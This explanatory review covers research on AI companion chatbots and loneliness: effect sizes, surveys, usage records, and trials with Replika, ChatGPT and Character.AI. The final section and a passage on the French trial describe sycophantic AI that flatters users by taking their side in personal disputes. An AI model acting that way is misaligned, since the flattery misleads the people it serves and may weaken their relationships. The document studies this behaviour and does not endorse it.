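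Studies usually find smaller differences when the alternatives they compare are more alike. In health professions education, new teaching methods typically beat no teaching by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, but two active methods often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*). Researchers who compare similar alternatives therefore need many more participants.

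### Effect sizes and sample sizes

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose people spend an average of ten hours a week with friends, with a standard deviation of five hours. If chatbot users average nine hours, Cohen's d is 0.20. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but an hour less with friends each week may not be a small loss.

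The effect size d is a difference divided by a standard deviation, and the choice of standard deviation affects the result. For weekly measures, Ibrahim and colleagues averaged each person's answers and used the standard deviation of those averages. Averages vary less than single answers, so this tends to give a larger d for the same difference.

To find out how many people a trial needs, start with the noise. With n people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the groups vary with a standard error of √(2/n), measured in standard deviations. At the usual 5% level, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that point 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

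people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

| True effect (d) | Change in weekly time with friends, in the example | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 hours | 63 |
| 0.40 | 2 hours | 98 |
| 0.20 | 1 hour | 392 |
| 0.10 | 30 minutes | 1,570 |

Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. These figures assume that researchers compare the groups once, at the end. Adjusting for each person's starting score removes some of the noise. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, the 1,570 falls to about 565. Zhao and colleagues made such adjustments and planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3, but the effect on loneliness was about 0.10.

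The same rule can be used to interpret a null result. Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 people, or about 91 per group, enough to detect a d of 0.41. They analysed the 155 who finished, which raises the smallest detectable d to 0.45, or more than two hours a week in the example. If Replika reduced its users' time with friends by an hour a week, a trial of this size would miss the effect about three times in four. The finding of no significant effect on loneliness or social health therefore does not rule out small effects, good or bad.

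Small trials can also overstate effects. With 155 people, a difference has to reach about 0.31 to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.10, any significant result will be at least three times the true size. Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper bounds for this reason, and because journals favour positive findings.

### What can still go wrong

Most of these measures rely on self-reports. Two weeks after the deactivation experiment ended, participants who had gone fourteen days without AI reported using it less than the comparison group, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. People may be no more accurate about their hours with friends. They may also misjudge what affects their relationships. In the Replika trial, participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike gave it more credit for helping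 their relationships, but their social health scores were no better.

People also drop out of these studies. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their sample within a year, and heavier chatbot users and people with higher well-being were more likely to leave. Uneven dropout between groups can undo the benefit of random assignment. Zhao and colleagues lost 14% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks and 26% of the comparison group. If the people who left the comparison group were its less lonely members, giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. Statistical corrections can help, but they assume that people who left resemble people who stayed and had given similar answers earlier.

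Participants may guess what researchers hope to find. Someone who is paid to give up AI and then asked to report how many people she has met can probably work it out. Zhao and colleagues had the comparison group give up AI for one day, so that both groups had a similar task and similar reasons to guess. This reduces the problem, but giving up AI for fourteen days is still more noticeable than giving it up for one. Ibrahim and colleagues could limit guessing more easily because they could keep participants from knowing which version of the AI they had.

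Most of the trials last two or three weeks. That is long enough to change whom someone asks for advice on a given night, but friendships form and fade over months, and expectations of friends may change just as slowly. The chance to return a favour can also take weeks to arise. The woman's friend had his own quarrel some weeks after hers, so a two-week trial could have ended before he needed her.

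## What surveys and usage records show

In late 2021, Stanford researchers emailed randomly chosen Replika users and invited the students among them to fill in a long questionnaire. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,006 students who had used the app for more than a month. At the time, Replika combined GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with prepared scripts, so it was far less fluent than today's companions.

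On a standard loneliness scale, 90% of the students were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% also said they had a medium or high level of support available. Some may have counted Replika as part of that support, but most of these students seem to have been lonely despite having people to turn to. About half described using Replika as a friend or companion, and 37% reported no benefit from it.

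In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had kept them from attempting suicide. Among the other 976, 23% said it had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced those relationships, and 69% reported neither effect. Among the 30, 37% reported stimulation and 13% reported displacement.

Three students reported stimulation for every one who reported displacement, but this ratio is weak evidence. The sample excluded anyone who had given up Replika within a month, and there was no comparison group. People also have trouble noticing displacement. A student who used to call his brother on Sundays may not notice that he has stopped. The thirty accounts deserve to be taken seriously as testimony, but they can't show how often Replika helps or harms people in that state. Maples and colleagues ask for further study before anyone draws conclusions.

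### A few heavy users

Usage records don't depend on what people notice or remember. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier detected one specific behavior, such as the user seeking emotional support or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. In a preliminary check of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

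The researchers followed heavy users, defined as anyone among the top 1,000 voice users on at least one day. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Each cue appeared regularly only among the 10% of users who showed it most, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Because the study followed heavy users, that 10% is a far smaller share of all ChatGPT users.

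If the effects on relationships are as concentrated as these cues, they will be hard to see in averages. Suppose one user in ten spent two hours less with friends every week and nobody else changed. The average would fall by 12 minutes. If time with friends has a standard deviation of five hours, as in the earlier example, Cohen's d would be 0.04, and a trial would need almost 10,000 people in each group to detect it.

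Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a short survey of voice users. Few respondents considered ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face, and heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to do so. The answers matched behaviour to some extent. Among about 400 people whose replies the team could link to their conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues.

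Over periods of up to three months, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most heavy users and rose for a small group. Some of the decreases may be a return to normal, since people entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use. The researchers could not tell whether the increases were caused by using ChatGPT or by events in the users' lives. The records also don't show whether heavy users had friends or were seeing less of them. In a trial described in the same paper, people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up socialising less, but they chose how long to use it, so the trial doesn't establish that longer use was the cause.

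Few people outside the companies can check such findings, because conversations with chatbots are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is studying court documents and simulated users instead. Court cases about alleged harm can show how a bad outcome developed, but not how common it is.

### Who seeks companionship

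Researchers can also see private conversations by asking users for them. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated conversations. All participants had used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. The paper is the finished version of *The Rise of AI Companions* and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

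Estimates of how many people use Character.AI for companionship vary widely with the measure used. Only 12% of users surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among users who donated their chat records, 93% had at least one conversation that software classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were fiction, including one classed as emotional support in which the user asked a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict.

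Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, as social compensation predicts. The difference was small, about three percentage points for each standard deviation in network size. People with smaller networks were also more willing to confide in chatbots. Single people, however, were slightly less likely than people with partners to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

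The researchers then compared well-being scores, which averaged answers to six questions on topics such as mood, loneliness and life satisfaction. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than others who used them equally intensely. The gap between single people and people in relationships was about the same, at 0.47.

Among people who used chatbots for companionship, those with few friends had about the same loss of well-being as the others. This is evidence, though not decisive, against social compensation, the idea that AI companionship makes up for missing friends. If it did, people with few friends should have had a smaller loss. But if the unhappiest of the people with few friends are the ones who seek out AI companions, a modest benefit would not show up in this comparison.

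People with more confidants generally had higher well-being, but this association was weaker among those who used chatbots intensely. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefit of friends. The result also fits social compensation, which would predict that intense use is most strongly associated with higher well-being among people with few friends. That association was 0.36 for people one standard deviation below the average network size and 0.14 for people one standard deviation above it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

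Neither reading deserves much weight, because the intensity score partly measures enthusiasm. It includes how proud people were of using chatbots and how sorry they would be to lose them. In the donated conversations, intense use had no clear link with well-being.

### Confiding in something that can't confide back

Telling people about oneself usually goes with closer relationships and better well-being. In this survey, the pattern depended on why people used chatbots. Leaving out the other terms, the estimate was:

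change in well-being = 0.08 × disclosure − 0.38 × disclosure × companionship

Each standard deviation of greater willingness to confide in chatbots went with slightly higher well-being among most users (0.08). Among people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, it went with clearly lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, where −0.38 is the difference between the two groups).

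The same calculation for intensity gives a milder result than the paper's summary suggests. Intense use was associated with higher well-being among other users (0.30) but had almost no association with well-being among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01).

The −0.30 comes from a group of only about 133 people. When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, the companionship group grew to half the sample and the difference was no longer significant.

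Zhang and Zhao gave Stanford HAI several possible reasons for the result, including that a chatbot cannot share personal information in return. This fits the experiment by Sprecher and colleagues in which strangers liked each other more when they took turns disclosing. But it explains the survey result poorly. A chatbot is equally unable to reciprocate when someone uses it for fun, and those users were no worse off for confiding in it. A lack of reciprocity would also explain why disclosure brings no benefit, but in the survey it went with lower well-being. Explaining that requires another factor, such as people confiding in friends less. Characters on Character.AI can also describe troubles of their own, though these are invented.

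The alternative explanation is that distressed people have more to disclose, and the donated conversations support this. Emotional distress came up in 61% of the highly disclosive material and suicidal thoughts in 18%. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent. Others traced long-standing mental health problems to childhood trauma. Character.AI did not cause these problems, although it may have done little to relieve them.

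This explanation also assumes that people who use chatbots for fun disclose happier things. The survey asked how comfortable people were confiding, not what they confided. Still, this seems a smaller assumption than those the reciprocity explanation requires. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that low well-being may come first. To test their explanation, researchers could randomly assign companionship users to characters that do or don't talk about themselves, and measure well-being before anyone starts confiding.

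### Which comes first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed people every four months for a year to try to establish whether loneliness or social chatbot use came first. The sample was 2,149 adults, half in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each of the four waves, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, so this group is much broader than the companionship users on Character.AI.

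The single question about emotional isolation and the broader measure of social connection gave different answers:

| Measure | Did lonelier people use chatbots more four months later? | Did people who used chatbots more feel lonelier four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant change |

The effect appears to run only from social connection to chatbot use, partly because social connection is more stable, as the Association for Psychological Science points out. If someone's social connection score hardly moves in four months, there is little change for chatbot use to predict. The score can still predict how often that person opens a chatbot, because chatbot use varies more easily.

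The change in answers to the isolation question may be real, but a noisy question can also produce a link where there is no effect. Suppose a lonely man answers the first survey on a good day and says he feels only slightly isolated. He uses a chatbot heavily because he is lonely, but his answer understates how lonely he is. Four months later he answers on an ordinary day and reports more isolation, so the chatbot appears to have made him lonelier. Longer scales are less prone to this error, which could be why the link disappeared on the broader measure.

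Folk and Dunn checked a rival explanation, that some upheaval both isolates people and sends them to chatbots. They asked about moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, and none of the other events predicted more use either. This makes upheaval a less likely explanation. It also counts slightly against social compensation, since someone who has just lost a partner would seem likely to turn to an AI companion. However, there were probably few breakups in any four months, and only 979 people completed all four waves.

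Folk and Dunn suspect that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. That could explain a rise in isolation, but so, equally well, could people coming to expect more from each other. The woman who quarrelled with her sister could talk to her friend as often as before and still feel more isolated, because he now seems slower to understand her than the chatbot.

### A year before and a year after

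*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Reddit posts rather than survey answers about how people feel. The researchers found users who had posted about "my Replika" and collected everything those users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community.

They could not assign people to use Replika, so they built comparison groups from other Reddit users. One group posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and a third about films or cute animals but not about AI. The researchers matched users on how much they had posted, the words they used and how much distress their posts had expressed, which left 1,984 Replika users and between about 5,700 and 6,800 people in each comparison group. They then estimated Replika's effect with a method called difference-in-differences:

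effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among similar users)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a pandemic or a general shift in how people write on Reddit.

By this method, signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts all increased among Replika users relative to every comparison group. Replika users also wrote more about other people. The relative increase in loneliness comes almost entirely from a decline in the comparison groups. On the paper's scale of change, loneliness in Replika users' posts rose by only 0.03, while it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the other groups. The result for suicidal language is more worrying, because it rose by 0.12 among Replika users and fell by 0.10 to 0.19 in the other groups.

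Replika may have kept people lonely who would otherwise have recovered, but the matching could also have produced this pattern. To find film fans who sounded as lonely as Replika users, Yuan and colleagues had to choose people who had posted an unusual amount about loneliness that year. Many of these fans may have had a bad year and then recovered, whereas Replika users may have been lonely for longer. The researchers checked that the groups had been changing in parallel beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

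The dates cause more trouble. Someone might use Replika for a year before first posting about it on a forum, so the "before" period may include plenty of use. By definition, only the "after" period includes posts in communities where people discuss their loneliness and their companions. Replika also abruptly removed erotic roleplay in early 2023, near the start of the period from which the researchers drew their users. This upset many people, and some may have joined the forums to complain.

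The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, whose accounts address the effect on friendships more directly. One young woman with a partner said she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough. She had tried to put people first, but usually ended up in bed talking to Replika. A widowed man who kept running out of things to say to a friend practised on a character who resembled her, and found it helped him get his thoughts in order. Another man's chatbot advised him to seek out other people, but he had nobody to turn to.

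The woman describes displacement, the widower describes rehearsal, and the third man describes a need for company that the chatbot could not fill. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, gives most weight to displacement. In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, she says that unconditional support from AI raises the perceived cost of human relationships, and that over time "people stop reaching out". This is close to Homans' idea that the cost of calling a friend includes the alternative one gives up. But we can't tell how common displacement is from 18 people recruited mostly through companion forums, and the Reddit data don't record whether anyone saw their friends less.

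### Displacement or social compensation

Lonelier people and people with fewer confidants seem somewhat more likely to seek company from AI. This supports the part of the social compensation hypothesis about who turns to AI. It does not count against displacement, because someone can turn to a chatbot out of loneliness and then tell it the few troubles they would otherwise have told friends.

Later loneliness does not prove displacement either. A man with nobody to call may grow lonelier over a year whether or not he uses a chatbot, and he might have felt worse without it. He and the woman would look the same in a survey, because both started out lonely, used AI more and ended up lonelier.

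The most direct evidence of displacement comes from users' own accounts, including those of the 8% of student Replika users who described it and the young woman who no longer wanted friends. These accounts are enough to conclude that displacement happens to some people, but they give no reliable estimate of how many. More of the students reported stimulation than displacement.

Recordings from 22 studies suggest that people were already talking less before chatbots could have been the cause. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke each day fell by an average of 338 every year, according to the Association for Psychological Science. An evening with Replika may therefore replace texting or television rather than conversation, and a user who talks to fewer people this year than last might have done so anyway.

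Repeated surveys could be much more useful for testing whether chatbots replace conversations with other people if every wave asked how many times respondents had taken a problem to someone they know. If that number falls faster among people who start using chatbots than among similar people who don't, replacement is the more likely explanation. If the number was already zero before someone started using a chatbot, the chatbot did not replace any of these conversations.

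## What trials of assigned chatbot use found

Randomly assigning chatbot use avoids a problem with surveys, which have difficulty showing whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In the shortest trials, people felt less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. Trials of two to four weeks that compared chatbot users with people doing something else found no lasting reduction in loneliness, and the largest of these trials found an increase.

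### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested a claim from an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors, who said the app made its users less lonely. The researchers built a chatbot called Jessie on GPT-3 and instructed it to be a creative, talkative companion. They recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and assigned each person one activity for 15 minutes. Some talked to Jessie, some exchanged messages with another person from the site, some watched YouTube and some did nothing. A fifth group talked to Jessie after being led to expect a human. Everyone answered the three UCLA loneliness questions before and after, on a 100-point scale.

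| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Messaging a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

The paper concludes that the chatbot eased loneliness as much as a person did. The two drops are almost the same, but the groups were small. Calculated from the paper's test statistics, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6.6 points, nearly as much as either drop. The experiment would therefore probably have missed even a large difference between the chatbot and a person, in either direction. The chatbot reduced loneliness by 3.7 points more than YouTube did, but that difference is also within its margin of error, about 4.7 points.

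The person in this comparison was an anonymous stranger who was paid to type. The woman who quarrelled with her sister would be choosing between a chatbot and a friend who knows them both, and the experiment didn't test that choice. The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when they included the people who had answered its confusing question wrong.

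People who talked to the chatbot ended up less lonely than they had predicted. This matters for exchange theory because the comparison level for alternatives depends on what people believe they could get elsewhere. Someone who has never tried a chatbot may consider it a poor alternative to calling a friend, but one good conversation could change their mind.

In a later experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared three chatbots built on the same model, GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 among those who talked to a formal assistant. It didn't fall among those whose chatbot would help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. People rated how far they felt heard at 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. So the sense of responsiveness that psychologists of intimacy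 emphasise can come from wording alone, at least for 15 minutes. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for most of the companion's advantage, but the companion also seemed more competent, and the researchers didn't vary the two separately.

### The same chatbot for a week

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the relief lasts by asking one group to talk to an improved Jessie for 15 minutes a day for seven days. Another group only reported their loneliness once a day. Among the 314 people who finished the week with Jessie, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. This drop occurred every day and was largest on the first.

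The relief from using the chatbot did not build up over the week. Loneliness declined in both groups, by 0.9 points a day among chatbot users and by 1.4 points a day among people who only answered the questions. The researchers suspect that the daily check-ins themselves made participants feel cared for.

The comparison between the groups also favors the chatbot, because it compares users' loneliness just after a pleasant chat with the other group's loneliness at an ordinary moment. Scores from before each session are a fairer comparison. Chatbot users averaged 36.6 at that point, while the other group scored 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. People seem to have started each new session about as lonely as they would have been without the chatbot. The final version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions" in loneliness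 after use.

### Three weeks with Replika

In the small trial by Guingrich and Graziano, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with word games. But after one week and again after two, the Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game group. This difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

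If a chatbot satisfied the need for company, as corn satisfies Homans' pigeon, the wish for company should have weakened. Talking to Replika may instead have given people a taste for conversation, or reminded them of what they lacked. The result may also be due to chance, since the researchers compared the groups on five outcomes at several dates. They asked people about wanting company, so the answers can't show whether anyone contacted a friend.

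The paper puts more weight on anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute a humanlike mind to something that isn't human. Participants who wanted company at the start anthropomorphised Replika more, and those who anthropomorphised it more said it had a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers combined these two links in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association runs through a third factor:

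0.54 (wish for company → anthropomorphism) × 0.30 (anthropomorphism → reported impact) = 0.16

The whole association between wanting company and reporting an impact was 0.29, so a little over half of it ran through anthropomorphism.

This result doesn't establish that anthropomorphism changes relationships. Although the trial chose at random who got Replika, participants who wanted company or saw a mind in the chatbot may have differed from the others in other ways. Participants also rated the "impact" themselves, and the measure counted help and harm alike. Scores on the separate social health scale did not vary with anthropomorphism.

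Some people attributed a mind to the word games too, and they tended to report that the games had affected their relationships (a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for Replika). This is a further reason for doubt, because a word game is unlikely to change anyone's friendships by seeming conscious. Part of the pattern may come from people who give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about.

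Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their assigned activity. Of those who replied, 62% of the word-game group had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika group had kept talking to the chatbot. This offers some reassurance that companion apps don't hook everyone who tries them. It also means that most of the Replika group had no great wish for an AI companion, so they may respond quite differently from people who choose to download one.

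### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice of topic).

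Neither the voice nor the topic made a significant difference to how people fared. Kirk and colleagues likewise found no overall effect on well-being when they varied how strongly a model acted as if it wanted a bond with the user. But the ChatGPT trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so its null result means only that the versions did about equally well or badly. Its participants became slightly less lonely, but this isn't evidence that the chatbot helped, because people in the Jessie trial who only answered questions also became less lonely.

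The other result, which drew more attention, was that participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. These associations were small, and they are no better evidence of cause than a survey's would be, because participants decided how much longer than the five minutes to use it.

Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Half the participants are having a bad month, talk to it for 15 minutes a day and finish with a loneliness score of 50. The other half talk to it for only the assigned five minutes a day and finish at 40. Loneliness would be one point higher for each extra minute of daily use, even though ChatGPT caused none of the difference.

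Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would help account for a bad month that had already begun, but not for a breakup in the second week, which could lead someone to use ChatGPT more and see friends less. To learn how time spent with the chatbot affects people, researchers would have to assign that time, for instance by closing the app after five minutes for some people and after thirty for others.

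### A student, a chatbot or a journal

The University of British Columbia trial did include a human alternative and lasted long enough for people to get to know each other. First-semester students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another first-year student picked at random or keeping a journal. Li explains in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025) that the chatbot, Sam, followed principles from relationship research and was meant to behave like an ideal supportive friend. All three activities took place on the messaging platform Discord, and those texting had to send one meaningful message a day, according to a summary by Lila Metko for the newsletter BrainPost.

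UBC reports that the chatbot Sam improved students' mood, but only the students who texted each other became less lonely. This result is more useful than the 15-minute experiment's finding that a chatbot and a stranger had similar effects, because the students reported their loneliness after two weeks rather than their feelings at the end of a conversation.

The human pairs had some advantages other than having a human partner. They met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, and a third exchanged contact details at the end. They were also new to the same university, at a time when many students are looking for friends. Few were severely lonely at the start, so the result may not extend to people who are.

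Li thinks another problem with the chatbot was that "you never have the chance to give something back", as she told UBC. This fits the students' tendency to respond in kind more often to a person than to Sam. It also fits evidence that strangers like each other more when they take turns and that people who help others live longer.

But a fellow student differs from Sam in many ways, and any of them could explain the result. A student can later become a friend. A student also has limited time, so receiving their attention is evidence of being liked. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Fortune that talking to a chatbot doesn't provide the sense of being known by another person. Students may also have responded in kind because they already felt close to their partner, in which case giving would not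 be the source of the bond.

A further trial could isolate the effect of giving support. Every participant would text Sam, as before, and each day would also read a short message from a real first-year student about something troubling the student. Half would write back with advice or comfort, and the other half would write to the same student about their own day. The student would read everything but could not answer.

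Both groups would then use the same chatbot, write the same amount and have a real reader, with no prospect of a reply or a friendship. They would differ only in whether they had helped. If the helpers became less lonely than the others, Li's explanation would have much stronger support. If they didn't, the benefit of texting a student probably comes from being known, being liked or having someone to meet for coffee. Because the two groups would be doing such similar things, the trial would need several hundred people in each.

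### A month of personal conversations in France

The largest of these trials had the most negative results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people assigned to AI rated their conversations as pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family.

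Participants could choose their tool, such as ChatGPT or the French assistant Le Chat, and were free to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. Most people who use AI for support use a general-purpose assistant, so this trial is closer to typical use than the others.

Before collecting the data, the economists published their methods and hypotheses in *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). They did not commit themselves to a direction. AI conversations might help people sort out their feelings and strengthen their relationships, or they might encourage brooding and take the place of company. The main analysis estimates this equation, here with loneliness as the outcome:

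loneliness after = α + β × (assigned to AI) + γ × (loneliness before) + other characteristics

"Assigned to AI" is 1 for people asked to talk to an AI and 0 for everyone else, so β is the average effect of being asked to have the conversations. People are analyzed in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the instructions. This keeps the comparison fair, since people who comply may be unusual, but it makes the estimate smaller than the effect on those who talked to an AI every day.

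The working paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Fréget and colleagues planned for about 8,000 people to finish the trial, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, or 18 minutes in the earlier example of weekly time with friends. A statistically significant rise in loneliness in a trial this large could therefore be anything from slight to serious. It also need not contradict the Replika trial, which would almost certainly have missed an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

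The increase in dinners eaten alone is the closest any of these trials comes to showing displacement. A brief conversation doesn't take up a whole evening, so lost time is unlikely to be the main reason. Homans would say that people who have just had some comfort want less of it from others. That explains the dinners but not the depression, since people who stay in because they have been comforted should feel better. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding and so leave people less inclined to go out, which would explain both results. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, bears more directly on whether AI conversations reinforce grievances.

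The chatbot may not have caused the brooding, however. The control group had no daily task, while the other group had to dwell on personal matters every day for a month, which might lower some people's mood whether they used a chatbot or a diary. A third group that kept a journal would have shown whether the chatbot was responsible. Participants also knew what they had been assigned to do, so anyone who thinks of AI as isolating might have reported more isolation. Such expectations are less likely to distort a count of dinners than a rating of mood, but the count is still self-reported.

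### Why minutes and weeks give different answers

The short and long trials measured different things. Jessie's users reported how they felt as they closed the chat, whereas the students and the French adults reported how lonely they were after weeks spent mostly doing other things. So a person can feel better after every conversation without being any less lonely a month later.

Fifteen minutes is also too short for chatbot use to displace time with friends. The first Jessie experiment told participants to avoid any other social activity while it lasted, so the chatbot could not replace time they would otherwise have spent with friends. Over four weeks, people can turn down invitations, and the friends who invited them may stop asking.

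A rough calculation shows how the same chatbot could produce both results. Suppose a daily conversation lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points for two hours, which lowers her average over a 16-hour waking day by 0.75 points. If the habit also leads her to see friends a little less, and this makes her 1 point lonelier all day, she ends up 0.25 points lonelier on average. She would still be right to say that the chatbot helps whenever she uses it.

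Novelty may add to the difference. Loneliness dropped most on the first day with Jessie. Guingrich and Graziano describe an older trial in which 118 people grew less attracted to a chatbot called Mitsuku over seven short conversations and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was much less capable than current models, though. They also describe a five-week trial of newer chatbots, in which people who used the chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them.

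Averages over weeks could also hide a benefit for people with nobody to call. According to Osmonbekov, a New York pilot programme reported a decline in loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to an AI chatbot. That decline is hard to interpret without a comparison group, given how much loneliness fell among people who only answered daily questions. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare the effects on people who were more and less lonely at the start, and their sample is large enough to make the comparison informative. If the loneliest people also ended up lonelier, the case for AI as social compensation would be much weaker.

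Researchers could connect the two kinds of trial by asking participants at random times of day, for several weeks, how lonely they feel and whom they last talked to. The answers would show whether the relief lasts only minutes or until bedtime, and whether people talk to their friends less on days when they talk to a chatbot.

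## How agreeable AI changes what people expect of friends and family

The woman who quarrelled with her sister types three sentences into a chatbot, which replies that her anger makes sense and that she was right to speak up. She feels understood at once. Her friend would need to hear the whole story, and might then ask whether she had been fair. Many such exchanges with the chatbot could raise her comparison level, leading her to expect her friend to understand and agree as quickly.

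For an agreeable chatbot to affect a friendship, it has to give the user something they would normally get from a friend, and getting it has to change what they expect of that friend and how much they enjoy the friend's company. Ibrahim and colleagues tested these steps in five studies with 3,075 people. Most compared sycophantic and neutral versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The neutral version offered several perspectives and took no side.

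### Understanding without effort

The researchers first asked 228 Americans to describe a personal problem and rate the kinds of support they would want when discussing it with either someone close to them or an AI. Participants wanted much more emotional support, meaning understanding and care, from a person than from an AI (d = 0.77). They also wanted more esteem support, or recognition of their strengths, from a person (d = 0.64), but wanted practical advice about equally from both.

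An AI may provide emotional support even to people who did not go to it for that. Another 391 people used one of the two versions to discuss a problem. Those who used the sycophantic version rated it higher on emotional support (0.54) and esteem support (0.73), but about the same on practical advice.

In the next study, with 592 people, those who had just talked through a problem with the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make their usual confidant understand it (d = 0.18). A randomly chosen person from this group would expect to need more effort than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

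Users of the sycophantic AI also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). This larger effect suggests that the AI was replacing conversations with other people rather than raising users' expectations of them. Both effects looked stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. Some participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with chatbots, were also more willing to replace friends than partners. One thought AI was better than friends because it took no "additional social effort and time".

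### Three weeks of agreement

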